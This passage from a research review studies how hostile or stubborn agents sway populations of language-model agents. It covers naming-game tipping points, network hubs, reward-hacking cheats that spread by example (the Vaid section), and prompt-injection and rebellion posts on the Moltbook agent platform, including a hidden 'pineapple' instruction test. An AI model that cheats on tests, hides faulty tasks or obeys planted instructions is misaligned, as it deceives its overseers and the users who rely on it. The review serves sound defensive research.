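The experiments with solitary controls allow a rough division of the losses. The opinion figures below are averages over Fadel and colleagues' three networks and three models. The fact figures come from Wan and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on news stories.

| Condition | Variance of opinions remaining | Critical facts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 100% |
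| Same agents working alone | 56% | 81% |
| Honest discussion | 21% | 32% |
| Discussion with one malicious agent | not tested | 19% |

The solitary agents showed more than half of the groups' loss of variance in opinions, but only about a quarter of their loss of facts. Collecting private answers before discussion would therefore help to preserve evidence, but it would do less to preserve the range of opinions, because much of that narrowing occurs even without discussion.

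The solitary runs isolate the effect of discussion well, because the agents, prompts and starting messages stay the same, but they are a weaker test of whether the shared model causes narrowing. An agent working alone may drift because of the model's leanings, its instructions or the repeated rewriting of its own text. A better test changes only the model, as Chen and colleagues did with their mixed groups and Flechtner did with groups of models from several developers. Both found more variety, which supports the idea that the shared model is a separate cause of narrowing.

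To isolate the effect of a hostile member, an experiment must compare the same discussion with and without that member. The last row of the table only approximates this, since the malicious agent's presence also changed how the stances were divided. Ju and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running debates with and without a trained insider. But they measured accuracy, so the large drop they found doesn't show whether the insider also narrowed what the group discussed.

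### Whether narrower groups are more brittle

A group that has lost most of its facts and opinions might be easier to sway with one new input, but none of these studies tested this directly.

Wan and colleagues chose 100 dilemmas on which human readers agreed and which a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After a group discussion, the majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. Facts lost in the discussion may explain these errors, but each agent had also started with only part of the case and an assigned answer. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group that kept all its facts through the discussion.

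Fadel and colleagues ran each of 36 combinations of model, topic and network three times. All three runs reached the same type of ending, such as full consensus or a remaining split, in only 8 combinations. This suggests that small differences at the start can affect how far a group converges. However, each run also reshuffled the starting opinions among the agents, and the types of ending don't record which side won.

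The treatment-planning chain was brittle, because a remark about one agent's experience reversed the decision every time. This result shows that deference can make a system brittle. Huang and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the chain's inputs, so it does not show whether losing diversity has the same effect.

Narrowing could even make a result harder to overturn. If all 25 agents have moved to the same extreme, changing one final vote won't change the outcome, though changing an early message might have sent the whole group the other way. Researchers could test this directly by introducing the same false claim at different points in a discussion, with the original facts either kept available to the agents or allowed to gradually drop out, and counting how often the verdict changes.

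## Simulations of large agent populations

In the groups of up to 25 agents described so far, a hostile member could usually reach everyone within a few rounds. In a population of thousands, each agent may exchange messages with only a few others, so a hostile minority must also influence agents it never contacts directly. Researchers mostly study this with conventions, which are choices, such as a date format, where matching other agents matters more than which option they choose. Running a language model for every message would cost too much, so the largest simulations use stored records of how a model responds.

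### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name for something. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical rules. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows. When two agents meet, one says a name from its list. If the listener knows the name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

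Suppose the first and third of three agents know only the name Q, and the second knows only M. The first says "Q" to the second, which now knows both names. The second then meets the third and picks one of its two names at random. If it says "Q", both agents keep only Q, and all three agree. If it says "M", the third agent adds M to its list, so two agents now know both names. No agent sees the whole population, but repeated meetings eventually leave a single name.

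Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) adapted the game for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each meeting, two agents choose a name at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt lists what happened in the agent's last few meetings, usually five, and doesn't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on one name. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds of 24 meetings each.

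To test how stable a convention is, the researchers start with a population that has already settled on one name, so every agent remembers only successful meetings using that name. They then add a committed minority that always uses the other name. If the minority reaches the critical mass, the whole population switches. Otherwise, both names remain in use.

### Why populations tip

A simplified rule shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose all ordinary agents start out using Q, some committed agents always use M, and an ordinary agent uses M whenever at least three of its last five partners did. If 10% of a large population is committed, fewer than 1% of ordinary agents will have had that many M-using partners by chance. When those agents switch, M's share rises to about 11% and stops there.

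If 20% of the agents are committed, about 6% of the ordinary agents switch, which raises M's share to 25%. More agents then meet M often enough to switch, so the share rises to 28%, then 31%, and eventually everyone uses M. The critical mass under this rule is about 16.5%. Simple averaging has no such threshold, because an averaging agent moves a little towards M however rarely it hears M.

The critical mass depends heavily on how easily agents switch. It falls to about 3% if two meetings out of five are enough to make an agent switch, and rises to about 40% if it takes four.

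The published figures for the critical mass vary just as widely. Ashery and colleagues report that it is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models and was 25% in an experiment with people. In their own language-model populations, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, a single committed agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B in groups of 24, where the committed agents had to be a majority.

Differences in the tests may explain part of that range. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings, while the others remembered five. For the other models, a flip counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

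### Conventions that a model favours

The critical mass also depends on which convention the minority tries to replace. Ashery and colleagues traced this to a small asymmetry in how a model responds to its history. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose the names Q and M about equally often. After one meeting, they nearly always repeated a name that had matched and dropped one that had not, so neither name had gained an advantage.

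The difference appeared at the third meeting. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, M's share rose to 56%. Each agent that leans towards M also adds M to its partners' memories, so the preference grows.

Ashery and colleagues call the name that usually wins the strong convention and the other the weak one. Agents that have settled on the strong name rarely try anything else, so nearly all the pressure to change must come from the committed minority. Agents that have settled on the weak name try the alternative more readily, which helps the minority. In one Llama 3.1 population, the weak convention collapsed without any committed agents.

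An attacker therefore needs far fewer agents to push a population in the direction the model already leans. Testing single agents may not reveal that direction, because it sometimes appears only after agents interact.

### The effect of population size

The final version of the study by Flint and colleagues appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026. The researchers asked four models how likely they were to choose each of two words, given each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings. They stored the answers so they could simulate large populations without running the models again. They used 11 pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his".

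Larger populations settled on the favoured word more reliably. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Even without an attacker, a few chance meetings at the start can decide which option wins in a small population. Larger populations are less brittle but more biased, because these chance effects average out and the model's bias decides the outcome.

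A population's bias can also differ from that of its members. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents running on Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

In these simulations, every agent ran on the same model and could meet every other agent. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. The lean again grew with population size, although they could not test this version as widely.

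### Hubs and poorly connected agents

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stored responses to simulate networks of agents. It studies how conventions form among up to 100,000 agents and how committed minorities overturn them among 10,000. It defines the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

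In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five connections, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. In a more even network, most agents had four or five. The table covers 88 cases for each position, one for each combination of four models, 11 word pairs and two directions of attack.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, uneven network | Mean, uneven network | Median, more even network |
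|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| Random places | 16.0% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Poorly connected places | 34.9% | 36.6% | 15.4% |

On the uneven network, an attacker typically needed six times as many agents when they were placed at random as when they were placed at the hubs. The mean number needed at the hubs was much higher than the median because some conventions were very hard to overturn even from there.

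The three median minority sizes for the uneven network each correspond to about 16% of its connections. Its hubs have about 55 connections each, compared with an average of 8.6, so 2.6% of all agents are enough to reach that share. Randomly chosen agents have an average number of connections, so it takes 16% of all agents. Poorly connected agents have four or five each, so it takes 34.9%. On the more even network, the poorly connected and random minorities each hold about 13% of connections.

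This suggests that an attacker needs a certain share of the conversations, and that controlling hubs is the most efficient way to get it. The match is only approximate, because each median comes from a wide range of cases. A separate test without committed agents supports the same conclusion. Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all connections before every meeting, and hubs kept nearly the same lead in reaching 80% successful coordination. Their lead therefore came from having more meetings rather than particular neighbours.

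An owner who only counts the hostile agents could badly misjudge the danger, because a 3% minority may be harmless in one part of a network and decisive in another.

The network also mattered when the committed agents were placed at random, but its effect depended on the model. The next table gives the median critical mass for each model when any agent could meet any other and when each agent had only four fixed partners.

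| Model | Strong convention, everyone connected | Strong convention, four partners | Weak convention, everyone connected | Weak convention, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, populations with few connections were easier to overturn. A likely reason is that, with fixed partners, some agents meet the minority often. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone has four partners, about 5% of agents will have two or more committed partners. These agents will hear the minority's word in at least half their meetings and can then pass it on. The pattern was reversed for Llama's strong convention, so it is not a general rule.

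### Where averaging breaks down

*Network Topology Does Not Matter*, also from October 2026, seems to contradict these results. It tested eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) on 45 factual claims. Some were true, some were unsettled, and some were popular myths, such as goldfish having a three-second memory.

Each test began with a conversation in which the agent appeared to have already stated its confidence in a claim. The agent then received another participant's confidence figure and gave a new figure of its own. The study collected 73,080 answers, including some from control tests without a peer, and used them to check three assumptions behind averaging models.

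The first assumption is that an agent's new opinion lies between its old opinion and its peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside that range. When the two opinions were at least 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's opinion.

Many of these updates may show a model returning to its earlier opinion. If the conversation gives an agent 40% confidence in a myth and its peer 50%, the agent may drop to 20% because the model had already learned that the claim is false. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can represent this as attachment to an earlier opinion. The study therefore also counted only the updates that left the range against the direction the model drifts without a peer. These made up 38% of updates for the smallest model but only 4% to 13% for the other seven.

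The second assumption is that an exchange leaves the pair's average opinion unchanged, which holds when both agents give each other equal weight. But the average drifted. In the two smallest models, it rose by almost the same amount for true and false claims, which suggests that these models were agreeing with whatever claim they discussed.

Under the third assumption, a message's influence depends on who sends it, not how it is worded. In simulated populations of one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, average confidence ended at 0.30 when every message sounded certain and at 0.61 when every message sounded unsure, even though the numbers in the messages followed the same rules in both cases.

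These failures matter most in long discussions. Simple averaging predicted single updates reasonably well, but its small errors accumulated and led some populations to the wrong conclusion. The close fit that Abedini and colleagues found over ten rounds can still hold, because their equations included attachment to a first opinion and were fitted to the same discussions they described.

The study then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. Each agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour per round. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average. With four of the eight models, the populations mostly came to believe the false claims. In groups of 12 agents that ran the actual models, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by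 up to 0.82.

In the large simulations, up to 10% of agents stayed 95% confident in the claim. These stubborn agents barely moved the average but often prevented agreement. The share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 70% with the largest Qwen model.

The way the study measured agreement may exaggerate this effect. The study counted a run as agreement if the standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12. If 90% of agents settle on exactly 0.50 and 10% stay at 0.95, the standard deviation across all agents is 0.135, so the run fails the test even though the stubborn agents have influenced nobody. If the study included stubborn agents in the calculation, some of the drop in agreement could come from their own fixed opinions rather than their influence on others.

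### Whether the two network studies conflict

The two studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Passaro and colleagues | *Network Topology Does Not Matter* |
|---|---|---|
| What agents choose | One of two words | Their confidence in a factual claim |
| Reason to agree | Points for matching | None |
| Models | GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.1 70B | Eight models with up to 9 billion parameters |
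| Stubborn share | As large as needed to flip the population | Up to 10% |
| Position of stubborn agents | Hubs, random places and poorly connected places | No comparison of positions |
| Duration | Up to 100,000 rounds | 30 rounds |
| Success for the minority | The population adopts its word | The average moves towards 0.95 |

In both studies, the network rarely determined what a population agreed on when it had no committed agents. Passaro and colleagues found that the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" won nearly every run when everyone could meet everyone, but "he" usually won when each agent had four partners. The network had a larger effect on speed, and agreement took up to twelve times as long when agents had only four partners.

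The network matters much more when an attacker can choose where to put its agents, which Passaro and colleagues tested directly. Because the belief study did not, its evidence supports only the conclusion that connectivity predicts the average belief poorly. It doesn't show that a stubborn hub is harmless.

The studies still differ on how much influence stubborn agents have when they make up 10% of the population and are placed at random. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, this share was about enough to overturn a typical weak convention among GPT-4o agents, whereas in the belief study it moved the average belief by at most 0.15. The task probably explains much of the difference, because agents in the naming game lose points by disagreeing and have no factual reason to resist a new convention. But the models and the number of rounds also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much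 each factor contributed. A better test would run both tasks on the same models, with stubborn agents placed at hubs and at random.

### When a population returns to its old view

A third study found both patterns with a single method. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one agent saw everyone's current opinion and chose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described most of the choices:

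chance of choosing A = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and only 10% of agents support A, so m is −0.8. With a weak lean towards A (h = 0.1), an agent chooses A about 6% of the time. That is less than A's current share, so support for A shrinks further and the population stays with B. With a strong lean (h = 0.5), an agent chooses A about 23% of the time, so support for A grows and the population returns to A.

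De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding stubborn agents and later removing them. When the opinions concerned gender self-identification and biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents shifted the 50 ordinary ones, which kept the new view after the stubborn agents were removed. When the opinions concerned renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

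Every agent saw all the others in both cases, so the network can't explain the difference. The difference came from the balance between conformity and the model's own preference. This supports the idea that arbitrary conventions are easier to overturn than factual beliefs, since a model usually has less reason to prefer one word over another than one answer over another. It also means that removing an attacker may not undo the damage, because a population can get stuck with a view it would not normally choose. This could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT.

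The 35 stubborn agents were not a small minority, however. They made up 41% of all the agents present.

### Bad conduct that spreads by example

An agent can also influence others without arguing, if they can see what it does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work.

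Of the agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

Agents often cheated after seeing a single example. In a later experiment, the team instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which made some agents cheat without any example. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96% of cases instead of 44%, GPT-4.1 in 86% instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat in any of 84 cases and reported the faulty task every time.

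Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Seeing the cheats therefore had an effect separate from any sign that cheating was acceptable.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems tested, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

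The planted agent does not account for all of this growth. Only six agents could see its work in that first round, about 3% of the 191 that were free to choose, so most of the 11% must have started cheating for another reason. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been one, since 14% of agents in a separate test cheated after seeing six honest failures. The planted agent may have added to a problem that would have appeared anyway, and a comparison network without it would show by how much.

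The spread also depended on the task. On the other problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. In randomly connected networks 34% of agents cheated, compared with 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether the shape of the network had an effect.

Honest agents could also influence others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when the planted honest agents had warned their neighbours about the faulty task, compared with 30% when the planted agents had stayed silent. Timing mattered in smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

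*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar limit in a randomised experiment, where messages from peers had no effect on agents that had already decided whether to cheat. Before agents decided, one peer's admission of cheating could make them more likely to cheat, and one honest peer could make them less likely to.

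## What has been observed on open agent platforms

Most of the evidence from open agent platforms comes from Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. On an open platform, researchers see only accounts and messages. They don't plant the hostile agents themselves, as they would in a simulation, so they have to work out who runs each account and whether it changed what others think or do.

### How Moltbook works

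Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in themed communities, comment on other agents' posts and vote them up or down. They usually run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), such an agent registers with a single request, and its owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

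This procedure doesn't prove that an AI writes the posts. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, an unsecured database let people pose as agents. People had staged one of the most widely shared posts, in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language that humans couldn't understand. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, warns that outsiders can't tell whether an account acts on its own, follows a person's directions or has a person typing.

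People also steer the genuine agents. An owner chooses the model and writes its instructions, and Moltbook adds more. Every 30 minutes, an agent with the standard setup downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The checklist reaches almost every agent, so whoever edits it can change what they all do.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked several changes to Moltbook over 40 days. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step on the agents' checklist. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved.

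These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed at the same time. The researchers also attribute a surge of posts in mid-February to new instructions, but Ayan found a craze for creating cryptocurrency tokens in the same period. On February 9, the busiest day in that dataset, 96% of posts were short token-related commands.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that agent activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and concluded that people run most of the agents interactively. The peak could also occur simply because the owners' computers are on at those hours.

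Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders (Fortune, 2026). Since then, the number of posts seems to have grown much faster than membership. Ayan counted 175,036 agents and 2.2 million posts by the end of March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

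### How concentrated the activity is

Most studies of Moltbook measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average difference between two members of a group, divided by twice the group's mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of contributions by agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average number of contributions. If five agents write 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 posts, G is 0.4. If the fifth agent writes 16 posts instead of 6, G rises to 0.6. G is 0 when all agents contribute equally, and it approaches 1 in a large group when one agent contributes everything.

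The figures in the table come from Holtz (2026), *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*; Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), *Let There Be Claws*; and Ayan.

| Study | Period | What it counts | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Posts and comments | 0.839 |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Posts and comments | 0.861 |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Posts | 0.601 |
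| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Comments | 0.926 |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Upvotes received | 0.992 |
| Ayan | First 61 days | Posts | 0.746 |

Holtz's 0.84 covers posts and comments together, while Ayan's 0.75 covers only posts, which are less concentrated. Price and colleagues also counted both and got nearly the same result as Holtz, so Ayan's lower figure doesn't show that activity spread out as the platform grew.

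Inequality in posts was higher over 61 days than over 12, and the real difference is larger than the table shows. Price and colleagues' account totals imply that their 12-day figure of 0.601 includes accounts that only commented, counted as having zero posts. Among accounts that posted at least once, the figure would be about 0.41. Time explains part of the rise, since the difference in post counts between an account that posts every day and one that posts once and leaves grows with the length of the period.

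The samples also differ in size. Price and colleagues gathered 20,040 posts up to February 8. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses 290,251 posts up to the same date, even after excluding those repeated verbatim more than 1,000 times.

In Ayan's data, the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of all posts, an average of about 400 each. The most prolific agent wrote 10,235, or one every eight or nine minutes for two months. These agents did not necessarily lead the conversation, because 62.8% of all posts were token commands that nobody was meant to answer. Only about 4% of the agents that posted wrote both token commands and ordinary posts.

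Comments show more clearly who fills the discussions. In the data from Li and colleagues, ten accounts wrote about 42% of the 1.84 million comments, and the two busiest wrote more than 164,000 each.

### Unreliable votes

Upvotes look the most concentrated of all, but the early counts are doubtful. The most popular post that Price and colleagues found had 886,840 upvotes, though they could see only 15,083 active accounts at the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a post from the same period that explained a flaw in the voting system and included working code for sending 50 vote requests at once. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later and much larger dataset, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. Most likely, repeated voting inflated the early counts and Moltbook later corrected them.

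A few accounts produce much of the extreme inequality in upvotes. When Price and colleagues removed the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.837.

The inflated votes also weaken a finding about hostile posts. Zhang and colleagues flagged 15,915 posts and comments as attacks, including attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules. The attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. But the four highest-scoring attack posts, which all urged agents to rebel or break free, had about 2.8 million points between them. Without those four, the average would be at most 135, even if all the flagged items were posts.

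### Whether heavy posting brings influence

An account's volume is how much it writes, and its influence is how much it changes what others believe or do. In the data from Li and colleagues, the busiest commenter wrote 166,624 comments but received only 3,021. The most commented-on account received 4,462, or 0.2% of the total.

Li and colleagues looked for lasting influence in several ways, including ranking the accounts each day by PageRank, the Google method that ranks an account highly when other high-ranking accounts comment on it. The leaders' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days, and different accounts led on different days.

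The researchers also compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on a post. If the post had influenced an agent, the agent's later posts should have resembled it more, but on average they did not. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Agents also did not start to write more like their own most upvoted posts. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts.

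These tests are good evidence that ordinary conversation on Moltbook did not make agents' writing more alike in the first 12 days. But they could easily miss narrower effects, such as an agent accepting one false claim about a seller without any visible change in its writing overall. The comparison of posts before and after a comment also relies on agents that post often, and Li and colleagues found that those agents' writing changed the least.

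At least one practice did spread. Outside developers introduced the main token system, and about two thirds of the posting agents in Ayan's data used token commands. But owners had to set up their agents to take part, so the developers may have persuaded the owners rather than the agents.

### Bursts of attention

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) found signs of coordination in 30 days of data on 11,874 agents. They looked for bursts in which at least five agents commented or voted on a post within a ten-minute window early in the post's life. They found 5,479 bursts, which on average involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes.

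The researchers then compared each post that had a burst with similar posts from the same community and time. Posts with a burst received about six times as many comments and votes over their first five days. They also appeared about 3.4 times as often in snapshots of Moltbook's feeds taken roughly twice a day.

The first gap is partly built into the method, because the five-day total includes the comments and votes from the burst. The snapshots are better evidence, but they can't show that the burst caused the extra visibility, since an interesting post would get both quick comments and a good place in the feed.

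Five agents can also react within ten minutes without having arranged it. Thousands of agents check the same feed on a schedule, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within a minute. The bursts may therefore be normal behavior for automated agents. Mukherjee and colleagues treat coordination as a warning sign that needs a human check, not as proof of intent.

Moltbook's own accounts further complicate the result. In this dataset, the platform creator's X account was linked to 2,328 agents, and no other X account was linked to more than four. Mukherjee and colleagues say the creator made many of these agents for maintenance and testing. When they excluded activity from known accounts of this kind, the number of posts with a burst fell from 5,479 to 2,375. The remaining posts still appeared in the feeds about twice as often as similar posts without a burst.

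The study also reports that some agents' comments set off rapid activity. In the largest community, 99.75% of one agent's comments were followed by comments from others on the same post, an average of 144 each. But many of the agents in this analysis received no direct replies. A busy post will get more comments whatever the previous one said, so a better test would compare the activity after each comment with the activity after a moment on the same post when that agent stayed silent.

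The findings on bursts and on lasting influence are compatible, because a post can attract a crowd for a few minutes without changing what anyone writes the next day. A burst can also look like lasting influence. The account eudaemon_0 ranked first by PageRank over the 12 days that Price and colleagues studied, and it received the most comments in both of the other datasets. But in the data from Mukherjee and colleagues, 2,489 of the 3,191 comments it received were on a single post.

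That post warned about a security risk in the instruction files that agents install, which suggests that the account that attracted the most discussion was trying to protect other agents. Evidence that an account is influential is therefore not enough to show that it is hostile.

### Why agents barely influenced one another

Agents on Moltbook seldom hold the kind of discussion that narrowed opinions in the controlled experiments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of the threads with comments they examined, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Averaging models require agents to read one another repeatedly and revise their views, but most exchanges on Moltbook stopped after one message.

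This may be why Li and colleagues did not find that the agents' subjects steadily narrowed. The average subject settled quickly, but individual posts still differed widely. The agents also had different owners and instructions, unlike groups built from copies of one model.

The messages are still less varied than one would expect from their number. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact duplicates, and that seven texts made up 16.1% of everything on the site. Li and colleagues removed the most heavily repeated posts before measuring variety, so their result applies only to the remaining posts.

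### Simulated agreement

Copies matter most when a reader takes them for independent opinions. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026, *Science*) forecasts that groups of cooperating AI agents will infiltrate online communities and fabricate a consensus. The agents would imitate normal social behaviour and adapt to the people around them. Many people would appear to reach the same view, although the effective number of inputs might be one.

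Zhang and colleagues have since documented parts of this on Moltbook. In their nine-day dataset, 3,734 agents (13.7%) had similar names, were active at the same times or posted identical text. The researchers take this as a sign of shared owners. One cluster contained 141 numbered versions of the same name. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same token command 2,411 times.

That operation aimed to collect tokens, so it did not need to convince anyone. Price and colleagues noticed a group that comes closer to the forecast. Among the 100 best-connected agents, 14 formed a tight cluster, all promoting the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few communities. An agent that looked there for opinions on Nano could have mistaken one campaign for 14 separate endorsements. However, names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot hardly hid the accounts' purpose.

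A single account can also make a discussion look busier than it is. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 39.5% of commented threads, one agent other than the author wrote more than half of the comments. A thread with one comment meets this definition, so many of these threads must be trivial cases. Their count of 58,747 cases in which such an agent wrote at least five comments is more informative. The experiments on long arguments suggest that this much text from one source could sway some models, but nobody has measured whether it did here.

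The observed activity is cruder than what was forecast, and no study shows that it changed what other agents believed. The documented groups used identical texts, numbered names or open advertising, but these are also the signs that researchers searched for. They would probably have missed a group with varied names, writing styles and schedules, so the lack of sophisticated cases on record is weak evidence that none exist.

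### Separating influence from coincidence

To measure influence, researchers would need to know which agents saw a message and what they did next. Moltbook's public data don't show this. They give vote totals without the voters' names, and Mukherjee and colleagues had to estimate visibility from 31 snapshots taken about ten and a half hours apart.

Even complete viewing records would not show whether a post changed agents' views, because the agents that read it may already have agreed with it. The best way to find out is for the platform to show a post to some agents and withhold it from others at random. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment of this type on a platform for people, where a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Moltbook could run the same test on agents. Without it, researchers have no control group, because they cannot observe the same platform without its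 most active accounts.

An unusual response can sometimes show that a post influenced an agent, even without a control group. One anonymous agent wrote a post containing a hidden instruction to reply with the word "pineapple" and the reader's username. Hardly any agent would write that by chance, so each such reply would be strong evidence that the post had controlled the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe the post as a test of which agents obey hidden instructions.

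The same researchers classified the responses to posts that their detector flagged as attacks. About 4.9% complied, 7.5% gave warnings or reported the post, and 17.0% discussed it as a philosophical idea. This suggests that attackers influence some agents, but it doesn't show how many of the agents that complied would have done so anyway, or how many were people or accounts under the attacker's control.

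### Separating attacks from accidents

Holtz found one phrase that an agent or agents had repeated tens of thousands of times. It might be spam, or a language model might have become stuck in a loop. The public text looks the same in both cases, so telling an attack from an accident requires records of who owns each account, what instructions the owner gave, and what the agent wrote in its private reasoning before it acted.

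The content of a message can help show whether a fault caused the repetition. Another text appeared 1,521 times and offered other agents a way to make money with their owners' digital wallets. Someone stood to gain from that, so a fault is less likely. But a plausible motive doesn't identify the owner, who may not have chosen the message. Agents can also organise themselves without an owner's permission, as the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 did, according to Anderson.

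Agents with the same owner are not necessarily hostile. A company might run 50 honest agents for 50 customers, and Moltbook's creator had reasons to run test accounts. Ownership records would still show how many independent parties are behind 50 matching opinions, which a reader needs to know before deciding how much weight to give them.

Bias is even harder to establish. In an experiment with exam questions, researchers can measure a hostile agent's effect by the drop in correct answers. But much of the discussion on Moltbook concerns consciousness, identity and the prospects of new tokens, which have no answer key. An observer can see that 14 accounts praise Nano but can't tell what honest agents would have concluded without them. Researchers could better estimate this influence by following claims that can be checked later, such as a report of a software bug or a prediction about a token's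 price, and comparing the agents that saw the claim with those that did not.

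## Combining rules that limit a hostile minority

An operator who can't tell which agents are hostile can still choose a combining rule that limits what a few of them can do. Computer scientists began designing such rules around 1980, for networks in which some machines fail or send false messages. The proofs that these rules work all assume a limit on the number of hostile members.

### Four agents and one traitor

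Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out that limit when hostile members may do anything, including telling different members different things. They later compared these members to traitors among Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, and researchers still call such members Byzantine.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the theorem for a group in which everyone can message everyone else, messages arrive on time and each receiver knows the sender. A procedure that guarantees agreement despite f hostile members exists if and only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. The group therefore needs at least four members to withstand one hostile member and at least seven to withstand two.

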